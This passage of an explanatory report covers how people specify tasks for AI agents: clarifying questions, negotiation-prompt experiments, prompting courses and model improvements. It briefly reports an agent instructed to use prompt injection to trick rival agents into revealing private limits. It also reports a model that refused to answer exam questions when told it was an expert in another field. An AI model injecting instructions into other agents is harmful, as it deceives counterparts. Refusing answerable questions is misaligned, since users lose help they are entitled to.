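Agents that could ask questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance lost to missing information. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions. The instructions required agents to clarify important details, so these results do not show how often they would have asked unprompted.

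### When an answer comes too late

An agent that asks halfway through a job may already have built on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 84 of the incomplete LHAW tasks. The researchers counted how many actions an agent needed with full instructions, then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. Agents could not ask for it themselves. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

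| What was missing | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Inputs, tool tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Inputs, coding tasks | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Limits, coding tasks | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On the tool tasks, explaining the goal after 10% of the work helped almost as much as explaining it at the start. By 30% most of the benefit had gone, and by 70% all of it had. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway, but on the tool tasks it added only three points by then. They also claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer, but on the coding tasks even the latest answers helped. Each row of results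 covers only about 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little, and the clearest result is the advantage of an early answer about the goal.

In another 300 sessions, which simulated office work, agents could decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came halfway through, which would be late for a question about the goal. These rates depend on more than the model, since Pu and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark and found that the three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs, respectively.

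### Why models ask too little or too vaguely

Developers train language models mainly to answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that the usual training signals reward fluent text, not how much a question reduces uncertainty, so models ask safe, generic questions. More reasoning does not necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

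*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example in which a generic question fails and a specific one works. A user asks for an operating loss figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. One model asks the user for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. Another asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and gives the right figure.

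Information gain puts a number on this difference. It measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. During training the developers know the correct result, so they can calculate the gain from a reply as

gain = ln P(correct result, given the reply) − ln P(correct result, without the reply)

where P is the probability that a model assigns to the result. If "2019" raises that probability from 50% to 95%, the gain is ln(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. If the user only repeats the request and the probability stays at 50%, the gain is zero. (These probabilities are invented.)

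Li, Wu and Meng use this measure in a training method called CIGAsk. The model earns one reward for a correct final answer and another for the information gained from each question. A fixed copy of the model calculates the gain, so the scoring stays the same as the model learns. To teach the model when to ask, the method also adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The score measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

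| Method | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt to choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk without the information-gain reward | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Full CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

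When the untrained model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Training reversed this. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates the trained model asks about each kind, roughly six in ten of its questions would still be unnecessary, which would annoy a busy person. The method also needs training examples that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous, and Li, Wu and Meng tested it only on small models, with simulated users who answered cooperatively.

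Deng and colleagues trained a separate small model that watches an agent at work and decides after each action whether to ask the user a question. They rewarded it for the information it gained about the user's goal and gave it no reward for staying silent. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so a vague question could not earn a high reward. Across five agents doing retail and airline customer service, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success. The gain is modest and comes from only 165 tasks, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions are better than many.

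Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ask several things at once. Pu and colleagues count compound questions as a fault, and found that they were the most common one. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) instead gives a model its highest reward for a question that covers every missing point. The owner can get the benefits of both by having the agent send one message with a numbered list of short questions. She is then interrupted only once and can see whether she has answered everything.

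### Gaps that show no sign of being gaps

An agent can ask only about a gap it notices. Suppose a business owner asks an agent to write payment reminders. If she forgets to say which ledger to use and the agent finds two, it can see that it needs to choose between them. But if she forgets to forbid any mention of legal action, the instructions still look complete, and the agent can write every reminder without asking about it. Gulati and colleagues note that limits may be "invisible until violated".

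In LHAW, questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success from 37% to 78% on tool tasks from which Pu and colleagues had removed what they call constraints. This result may overstate how well asking works for forgotten prohibitions. The constraints include thresholds and filters that an agent needs to get the right result, such as what makes someone a "top" customer. Pu and colleagues also left out tasks that still made sense after the deletion. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can carry out without suspecting that anything is missing. A forgotten prohibition usually leaves an instruction of this kind. Agents in AM-Bench, which did include missing prohibitions, rarely asked about them.

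UnderSpecBench showed that agents do not ask many more questions when the stakes are higher. Better training in asking questions may therefore do little for the limits that matter most. The owner is more likely to catch a forgotten limit if the agent tells her what it intends to do, because she can then object to an action she never thought to forbid.

### Asking for questions and a plan first

The owner can arrange for most questions to arrive before the work starts, when her answers are most useful.

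1. **Request questions and a plan before any drafting.** In a test by Pu and colleagues with GPT-5.2, an agent that planned before acting asked more often than agents using three other methods. It also did well on tasks that were impossible without the missing information, although a simpler method completed the most tasks overall.
2. **Tell the agent to check the records first.** This saves her from answering questions such as when an invoice was due.
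3. **Say which decisions need approval.** She has already listed instalments, interest and stopping deliveries. The agent must ask about these even if it feels sure, so they do not depend on its estimate of its own chance of error.
4. **Have the agent list its assumptions.** She can read an assumption in a few seconds and needs to reply only if it is wrong.

She adds these lines to "Chase the overdue invoices":

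> Before you draft anything, check my records for what you need. Then send me one message with your plan, your assumptions and a numbered list of questions, and wait for my reply. If you later have a question about a customer, leave that customer until I answer and carry on with the others.

The agent might send back a message with these points:

| What the agent writes | What the owner does |
|---|---|
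| Question: two customers share an address. Should I write to them separately? | Answers "yes" |
| Assumption: if a customer has paid part of an invoice, I will ask for the rest | Leaves it alone |
| Plan: I will copy each third reminder to the customer's managing director | Crosses it out, because it would embarrass the bookkeepers she deals with |

Asking the agent to raise questions would not have revealed the third problem, because the agent was not uncertain about it. She still has to read the drafts, because a plan can leave out details.

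Her instruction has grown to several hundred words, and she now shortens it. She moves the rubric to a separate sheet, and drops the warning about the accountant's ledger because the agent has no access to that file. She keeps some limits that her permissions already enforce, because the agent might otherwise look for a way around them. The complete instruction reads:

> Chase invoices more than a week overdue. I want to be paid soon, but keeping regular customers matters more. Use "Sales ledger", but go by the bank records if they differ. Marsh Joinery has until 30 November to pay. Dale Interiors is disputing its last delivery. First send me your plan, questions and assumptions, and wait for my reply. Then draft one reminder per customer, and list anyone you left out and why. Match the attached letters and check each draft against the attached rubric. You may offer up to 21 extra days if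 a customer's emails justify it. Do not send anything, change any record, mention legal action, use other logins or say anything my records do not support. Ask before offering instalments, adding interest or threatening to stop deliveries. If a customer who usually pays on time has cut back orders and someone new replies, tell me instead of drafting a reminder.

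## Whether specifying tasks can be taught

Suppose the business owner now wants her assistant to write instructions for other jobs, such as ordering stock, and wonders whether to send him on a course. Her decision depends on four claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People differ in how well they instruct agents | Many people write instructions for the same goal, and some people's agents do reliably better |
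| The differences persist | The same people do better again on another occasion |
| Training narrows the differences | People who receive training at random improve more than others, and those who started lowest gain the most |
| The gain carries over | Trained people also do better on tasks and models they did not practise with |

Mollick's comparison of his executive students with earlier classes tests none of these claims, because only the executives had AI tools.

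### One goal, many sets of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write two sets of instructions for AI agents haggling over a used Toyota, one for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The agents then negotiated over several rounds with other participants' agents. A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided $4,000 between them. Each person's bonus was the average gain of her two agents divided by 1,000. An even split in both roles earned her $2, and two failed negotiations earned her nothing.

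Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their own instructions. They also all had the same goal, so a smaller gain could not reflect a difference in preferences, as it might in ordinary business, where an owner whose agent collects less money may care more about her customers.

According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated for themselves, although some had predicted that agents would make outcomes more alike. Part of this variation was chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. To separate chance from the effect of the instructions, the researchers matched each agent with different counterparts, and found that results depended systematically on who had written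 the agent's instructions. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about the writers. Sometimes a trait predicted the opposite of what it predicted when people negotiated for themselves.

Imas and colleagues report in their slides that the characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings of the prompts explained 63%. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. The list can contain hundreds of numbers, so some of the 63% may reflect chance patterns. Still, the gap is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach the skill, because a course can change what people write much more easily than it can change their personalities.

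Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent to serve one's own objective. Their experiment is good evidence that people differ in this ability, at least on the task tested. It is weaker evidence that the differences persist, since each person wrote instructions for only one kind of negotiation. The differences may also partly reflect effort, which Imas and colleagues list as a possible source alongside ability, biases and other traits. If effort explains much of the variation, offering people a larger bonus might improve their instructions as much as a course would.

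They also use the term "specification hazard" for a risk that arises because instructions are incomplete and nobody can inspect the objective the model follows when it fills the gaps. The name resembles moral hazard, which is what economists call the risk that a self-interested agent will act against the principal's interests when the principal can't watch. Paying a human salesman a share of the price reduces moral hazard, but a similar reward would not help a seller who tells an AI agent to "get a quick sale" and forgets to mention the $18,000 trade-in offer. The agent might accept $17,500 because it gives more weight to speed than she does. Imas and colleagues argue that results with AI agents depend less on incentives and more on alignment, meaning how closely the agent's objective matches the principal's.

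### What the better negotiating prompts had in common

A larger competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests what a course might teach. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Participants first practised with the sale of a used lamp. The organisers then tested their agents on the sale of a table, an exercise they had not seen in advance. After receiving the results, participants had five days to test new versions before the final round, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

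Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. But the agents whose prompts GPT-4.5 rated as warmer gained more on average. They asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and reached more deals, though in the rental and job negotiations they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Agents whose prompts it rated as more dominant got better terms but failed to reach a deal more often.

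An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. If a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains £50 from each deal, it averages £45 per negotiation. A dominant agent that gains £65 from each deal but closes only 60% averages £39.

The prompt that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations told its agent to prepare before making an offer and to hide its reasoning from the other side. The preparation had five parts, most of which have a counterpart in the invoice case.

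| What the agent had to work out | Counterpart in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Its role and its main and secondary goals | The owner wants to be paid soon but cares more about keeping regular customers |
| How much each item under discussion matters | Whether she would rather have half the money now or all of it in a month |
| The acceptable range and the point at which to walk away | She will allow up to 21 extra days |
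| What the other side wants and knows | A customer who has cut back orders may be short of money |
| Which of several strategies suits the situation | A reminder, a corrected invoice or a phone call from the owner |

This prompt consisted mostly of questions for the agent to answer, which probably helped it work for both flats and jobs, where advice about lamps would have been little use. The agent also made the second-best impression on its counterparts of any agent in the competition.

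Another participant told an agent to use prompt injection, giving its counterparts instructions that tricked them into revealing their private limits. The agent was among the best at gaining value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. A supplier who wants repeat customers would have good reason to avoid this technique.

The competition does not show that adding warmth to a prompt causes better results, because participants chose how warm to make their agents. Those who chose warmth may also have written more carefully in other ways. The agents met as strangers and dealt only with other agents, whereas the owner's customers are people who remember her last letter. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

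Like the car experiment, the competition supports the claim that people's instructions differ in quality. But even if one person's prompt does well in several kinds of negotiation, that person might still write a bad prompt for a different job.

### Whether the same people do well again

To find out whether differences persist, researchers have to observe the same person several times. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) did this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* with 249 people, who each led six teams of people and six teams of AI agents. Half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams.

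Each team of one leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as finding the cause of a fault in a machine. Everyone held some of the clues, but nobody held enough to solve it alone. The leader questioned the followers and then stated how likely each of five answers was. The researchers had tested everyone's individual skills beforehand, so they could identify leaders whose human teams consistently did better than those skills predicted.

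Leaders made a large difference. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below. People who led AI agents well also tended to lead people well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for chance variation.

These two figures also indicate how steady each leader's performance was. The usual correction is

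corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. A reliability of 1 means that a test would rank people the same way every time, and 0 means that its ranking is pure chance. The square root here must be about 0.67/0.81, or 0.83, so leaders who did well on some puzzles generally did well on others. This is the best evidence for the second claim, although it covers one experiment and not months of work.

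Some of the correlation arose because the human and AI puzzles had the same structure, and a person who is good at such puzzles will do well with any team. When Weidmann and colleagues controlled for leaders' typing speed, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and skill at solving similar puzzles alone, the corrected correlation was still 0.69.

Leading these teams also differs from writing an instruction, because the leader had to extract information that followers already had, while the owner has information that her agent lacks. The puzzle is closer to her assistant's job, since he would have to get the facts from her before writing anything. Good leaders asked more questions than other leaders but didn't use more words, and their teams took more turns in the conversation. This suggests teaching the assistant to interview people as well as to write.

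The study also gives employers a reason not to train only those who volunteer. People who overestimated their own performance were somewhat more willing to lead a team of AI agents (correlation of 0.29). People in the lottery experiment were also poor judges of whether their own prompt would work well for them.

### Forty minutes of practice in writing requirements

Evidence that people differ doesn't show that lessons would help them. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested a lesson in a randomised experiment with 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. The lesson focused on requirements, which are statements of what the result must do or contain, such as "start the response with a summary".

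Before and after the lesson, participants had 20 minutes to write prompts that would recreate two existing programs, a simple game and a chatbot. They worked out what each program did by playing the game or reading sample conversations. Half of the score was the share of requirements on an expert's list that the prompt stated correctly. The other half was the share of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

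Fifteen participants spent 40 minutes describing the requirements of a Tetris game and an email proofreader to a tutoring program. If they left something out, the program gave a hint, such as asking what appeared at the top of the board. When they got a requirement right, it showed them an expert's wording. If their wording was vague, it could show them a game that fit their words but not what they meant. For example, "use keys to move pieces" might produce a game in which the pieces moved upwards. The other 15 watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

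| | Practice with requirements | Video and ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average gain | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Time spent on the final test | 19 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average length of final prompts | 796 characters | 458 characters |
| Changed a requirement when revising a prompt | 8 of 15 people | 2 of 15 people |

The group that practised with requirements improved mainly by leaving out less. They omitted an average of 3.2 requirements per person, down from 5.6, while incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Their scores for stating requirements rose by 25.4 points, but the scores for the resulting programs rose by only 12.7. Grading people only on their written instructions would therefore have overstated the benefit.

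Ma and colleagues suggest that ordinary practice failed because beginners wrote prompts so poor that ChatGPT's output didn't show them what to fix. They also cite an earlier study in which novice programmers may not have improved during 75 minutes of practice, even with test cases and the code their prompts produced. Feedback on the requirements themselves may be the important part of the lesson.

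The result supports part of the third claim, because training clearly raised the average score. But training did not visibly narrow the differences between people. Those who started with low scores gained no more than those who started with high ones, and the standard deviation in the trained group rose from about 15 points to 18. With so few people, this increase may be due to chance.

It also supports a limited form of the fourth claim. Participants trained on Tetris and an email proofreader, then took the final test on other games and chatbots. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model, the trained group's gain was 23 points, compared with 2 for the other group. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, and the final test came right after the lesson, so we don't know how much participants would have remembered a month later.

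The trained group wrote longer prompts and took more time, so the lesson may have persuaded people to put in more effort as well as teaching them what to look for. An employer might not care which of these helped, but a one-line reminder to check for missing requirements would be a much easier way than a lesson to get more effort.

The test also made requirements easier to identify than they are in practice, because participants were copying a program in which every requirement was visible. The owner has no finished example of what she wants, and some of her requirements are tacit. A person could learn to describe a Tetris board completely and still not think to mention that a customer has an extra month to pay.

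### Results from other trials

Training has had mixed results elsewhere. Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, had journalists write short texts with a language model before and after a lesson in prompting. Afterwards the journalists considered themselves more expert but found the model less helpful. Experts' opinions of the texts varied with the difficulty of the task, and readers' ratings improved on some aspects of quality but not on others. The journalists' added confidence is therefore a poor measure of what the lesson achieved. They may have found the model less helpful because they had learned to notice its faults, which would be useful in itself.

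Larger trials mostly concern students. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) notes that earlier methods of teaching people to prompt had not been tested in real classrooms, and describes a large randomised trial in a first programming course. The trial compares four methods that differ in how actively they engage students. The methods teach students to use a model to support their own learning, rather than to hand over a job and get back finished work.

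Two registered trials are still running. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* randomly assigns students learning about economics to one of four groups: no AI, AI alone, AI with training in prompting, or AI with training and incentives. Comparing the second and third groups should show what the training adds to having AI alone. The trial is due to end in December 2026. In Switzerland, *Using Generative AI Well* (2026) randomises whole schools and follows pupils until the end of 2028. It will test whether a brief course improves pupils' apprenticeship applications, their mock interviews and what they do after leaving school.

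Some seemingly relevant experiments don't test whether people can be taught to specify tasks. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. This design can show who benefits from access to AI, but not whether lessons in using it would help those who benefit less.

None of these trials tests people who delegate a long task to an agent that opens files, uses tools and works for an hour without supervision. For such a task, unlike a request for a short text or a small game, the principal has to set limits, decide which actions need approval and answer questions partway through. If she leaves something out of her instructions, the agent can also do damage before she sees any output. The evidence for training therefore covers only the work of describing a result, and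 how far it applies to the rest of the job is a matter of judgement.

### How much depends on knowing the subject

If specifying tasks is a general skill, the assistant can learn it once and apply it to invoices, stock and holiday rotas. If it depends mainly on knowing the subject, he would learn more from a month with the accounts.

The leadership study offers some evidence for a general skill. Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. The figure was still about 0.55 after the researchers adjusted for the leader's skill at the puzzle, fluid intelligence and typing speed. Squaring these figures gives variances of 0.42 and 0.30, so about 70% of the variance between leaders remained. Emotional perceptiveness, the ability to recognise what other people feel, also predicted success with AI teams, even among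 people of similar fluid intelligence.

But the single best predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well that person solved a similar puzzle alone. The puzzle also needed no specialist knowledge, because the clues contained everything the team had to know. In a job that takes years to learn, subject knowledge would presumably account for more of the difference between leaders.

Ma and colleagues likewise chose tasks that required little expertise, so their trial shows that people can improve without learning a new subject, but not how much that improvement would help them in a specialised one. Even so, ignorance of the subject caused some of the mistakes. Many participants, especially those unfamiliar with games such as Connect4, did not test what happened when nobody won, so they forgot to ask for a message announcing a tie. Ma and colleagues also cite research in which expert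 programmers revised prompts with more accurate details, while students often struggled.

The tie suggests how the two kinds of knowledge work together. A general habit, such as asking how a job could end, would have led a participant to look for a missing case, and someone who knew the game would have thought of a tie at once. A person who has only the habit can often ask an expert, but experts who lack it may never notice that anything is missing.

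In the invoice case, the assistant could learn to ask "Has anyone promised a customer something that isn't in the records?", but no course could tell him that the answer is Marsh Joinery. It may work best for him to ask the questions and the owner to answer them, as when he interviewed her about the furniture shop. If he works alone on a subject he doesn't know, he may write a clear, well-organised instruction that omits the most important fact.

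### What a course should contain

The experiments support some of the following content directly. The rest is a reasonable guess, because no trial has tested it.

1. **Finding what is missing.** Learners should compare their requirements with an expert's list and get feedback on each gap. This is the part with the best evidence. Phrases that are supposed to improve any prompt deserve much less time.
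2. **Seeing vague wording go wrong.** A teacher can carry out an instruction in a way that is literally correct but plainly unwanted, like the Tetris pieces that moved upwards.
3. **Interviewing someone who knows the job.** Each learner should write an instruction for a task that only a partner understands, and the partner should then say what it leaves out.
4. **Inventing awkward cases.** For a game, the case might be a tie. For an order of stock, it might be a supplier who can deliver only half.
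5. **Setting limits for an agent with tools.** Learners should use a copy of real records, so that they can see what the agent opens and changes without risking any harm.
6. **Revising after a failure.** In Ma and colleagues' comparison group, most people either left their prompts alone or changed only the wording. Learners should identify which requirement the agent missed or misunderstood, and change that.
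7. **Predicting the result.** Before each run, learners should write down how well they expect the agent to do. A record of wrong predictions may correct overconfidence better than a warning.

One course is unlikely to be enough. In an MIT Sloan article, the researcher Jahani says that prompting isn't a "plug-and-play skill" and that companies need to keep investing in training. The article also recommends giving employees time to experiment and software that makes it easy to test and revise a prompt.

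### How to test whether it worked

Students' satisfaction with a course is weak evidence that it works, as the journalists' results suggest. A company with enough staff could run its own trial by choosing at random who takes the course now and who takes it in three months. Those who wait should practise with an agent for as many hours as the others spend on the course. Otherwise the company can't tell whether any improvement came from the lessons or from the practice.

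Everyone would write instructions for several unfamiliar jobs before and after the course. For each job, the company would first collect the facts, limits and standards from the person who normally does it. Learners could question that person but would not see the list. An agent would then carry out each instruction several times on a copy of the company's records, since one good run may be luck. Graders who don't know who took the course would record four things:

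- whether the agent finished the job
- whether it stayed within every limit, including those that the learner forgot to state
- how many minutes people spent on writing, answering questions and checking
- how serious any mistakes would have been on the live records

To test whether the gain lasts and carries over, the company should repeat the exercise with different tasks and another model before the second group takes the course. To test whether training narrows the differences between people, it should compare those who started with low scores in each group. Some of them will have scored low through bad luck and will improve without training, so improvement among the first group's low scorers is evidence that the course helped only if it exceeds improvement among the second group's, who are still waiting for the course.

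The trial needs roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *d* is the smallest gain worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of *d*, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If *s* is 18 points, as in the trained group's final test, detecting a gain of 19 points takes about 15 people per group, 10 points takes about 50, and 5 points takes about 200. Ma and colleagues had 15 per group, so on these assumptions their trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so a company should expect a gain of less than 19 points from a similar lesson.

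The owner has only one assistant, so she can't run a trial of this kind. But she can give him two jobs before the course and two of similar difficulty afterwards, and have someone else grade the results without knowing which came first. Four jobs are too few to prove that the course caused any improvement, but she will see which facts and limits he still forgets to ask about. She can also work out how many jobs he must delegate before the course has saved as much time as it took. If it takes eight hours and saves ten minutes per job, he must delegate 48.

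## Whether better models make the skill less valuable

A course is worth the assistant's eight hours only if what he learns stays useful long enough, and developers release new models several times a year. Some people expect the skill of specifying tasks to disappear as models get better at intent inference, or working out what a person wants beyond what the instruction says. Others expect it to become more valuable, because a more capable agent can do more with a good instruction. The content of the skill may also change, so that choosing the right words matters less, while telling the agent the facts, limits and standards it has no other way to learn matters as much as ever.

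### How the gap between two writers can grow and then shrink

A calculation with invented figures shows how better agents could first raise the value of the skill and then lower it. Suppose an agent guesses each unstated fact correctly with probability *q*, and one wrong guess spoils the job. If the guesses are independent, a writer who leaves *n* facts unstated succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. On a short job, a skilled writer leaves 2 facts unstated and an unskilled writer leaves 6. On a long job, the skilled writer leaves 10 and the unskilled writer leaves 30.

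| Chance of guessing each fact | Skilled writer, short job | Unskilled writer, short job | Gap, short job | Gap, long job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2% | 23 points | under 1 point |
| 80% | 64% | 26% | 38 points | 11 points |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 17 points | 38 points |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 16 points |

An agent that guesses poorly usually fails, whoever writes the instruction. As the agent improves, it first becomes able to fill the few gaps in a skilled writer's instruction, so the skilled writer's advantage grows. Later it can also fill most of the gaps in an unskilled writer's instruction, and the advantage shrinks. The advantage is largest when the agent guesses about 76% of missing facts correctly on the short job and about 95% on the long job. If people give better agents longer jobs, the skill could therefore keep its value for some time.

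The result changes when the agent has no way to learn one of the facts. Suppose the owner promised Marsh Joinery an extra month by phone, and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing this however capable it is. The skilled writer mentions the promise, but it is one of the six facts the unskilled writer omits. If the agent guesses each of the other missing facts correctly 80% of the time, the skilled writer succeeds in 64% of short jobs and the unskilled writer in 3%. At 99%, they succeed in 98% and 10%, so the gap now grows as the agent gets better at guessing.

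The calculation assumes that the agent's guesses are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood what kind of business this is will probably get several facts wrong together. Wrong guesses then cluster in fewer jobs, which helps the unskilled writer. If the agent guesses either everything right or everything wrong, both writers succeed with probability *q* and the gap disappears. The calculation also ignores clarifying questions and assumes that the agent correctly uses every fact it has.

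### What a better image model did for good and bad prompts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from December 2023 that separated the effect of a better model from the effect of better prompts. It analyses the work of 1,893 people who tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and those in the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Software scored how closely each result matched the original picture.

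People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers also ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table gives the improvement over the baseline, which is DALL-E 2 with prompts written for DALL-E 2.

| Prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
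| Written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020, could be chance | +0.0164 |

About half of the improvement with DALL-E 3 came from the model alone. The rest came from people changing how they wrote prompts, and their new prompts helped little or not at all on the old model. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, probably because they saw that the model could use the extra detail. In this case, better instructions became more useful as the model improved.

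Jahani and colleagues also report that weaker participants gained more from the better model, which narrowed the gap between people. They describe their skill scale as running in deciles, but their averages fit only if it runs from 0 to 100. On that reading, the weakest participants gained about twice as much as the strongest.

They had predicted this narrowing with a formula in which quality is 1 − e^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is effort. A user who maximizes quality minus *kx*, where *k* is the weight given to each unit of effort, reaches a quality of 1 − *k*/(*θs*). Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.1 and two users have skills of 0.5 and 1. When the model's capacity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the less skilled user's quality rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the more skilled user's rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the gap halves.

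In this formula, a less skilled person can always make up the difference with more effort. That is plausible when the person can see the target, as participants also could in the trial by Ma and colleagues, but less plausible when the task depends on private facts. The experiment also compares only two image generators, and both are now old.

GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 had brought. It often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might make a picture more attractive but made it a worse copy. GPT-4 guessed at improvements from the user's words alone, whereas Claude in the lottery experiment had been given people's choices.

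### Which prompting tricks have lost their value

Advice on prompting often recommends particular phrases. A Wharton School group that includes Mollick tested several in 2025 and found few that worked reliably.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times per wording. Replacing "please" with "I order you" changed the success rate on some questions by up to 60 percentage points. The changes went in both directions and evened out over the whole set, so someone who tried both wordings on only one question could easily mistake the difference for a general rule.

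*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that threats and offers of money had no meaningful overall effect either. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the common advice to tell a model that it is an expert. Across six models and two sets of difficult exam questions, this did not reliably improve accuracy, and it could do harm. When told it was an expert in a different field from the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 11 of every 25 attempts, usually claiming to lack the relevant expertise. The paper recommends working on task-specific instructions instead.

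The Wharton tests used exam questions, which contain everything a person needs to answer them except knowledge of the subject. The tests are therefore good evidence about wording, but they cannot show whether supplying missing facts matters less with better models.

Other techniques have aged differently in different families of models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five kinds of prompt on 195 programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. The table shows how much three of the techniques changed the number of tasks solved compared with a plain request, with the older model first in each cell.

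| Models | Two examples | "Think step by step" | Examples of right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | +10%, +3% | −1%, −2% | +8%, +9% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | −6%, +2% | −3%, −1% | −5%, +6% |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | +11%, +12% | +10%, −4% | +7%, +12% |

The differences are small. GPT-4o's 3% gain from examples amounts to two or three extra tasks. All six models are also old, and Mistral Large is many times the size of Mistral 7B, so those two differ in more than age. But examples helped all three newer models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning helped none of them. Examples give a model information about the task, which may be why they have kept more of their value than a general request to think carefully.

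*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) claims more in its title than its findings support. It compared prompts for school mathematics on three generations of models and concluded that the best prompts must change as models improve, which is a reason to keep testing them. Plain organisation still seems to help. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared raw prompts with prompts improved by a checklist, on four types of task and three AI systems, and found that simple structure gave people better results with fewer exchanges. An owner can probably discard most of the clever phrases she has saved, but her list of things to mention is still worth keeping.

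### Newer models and vague instructions

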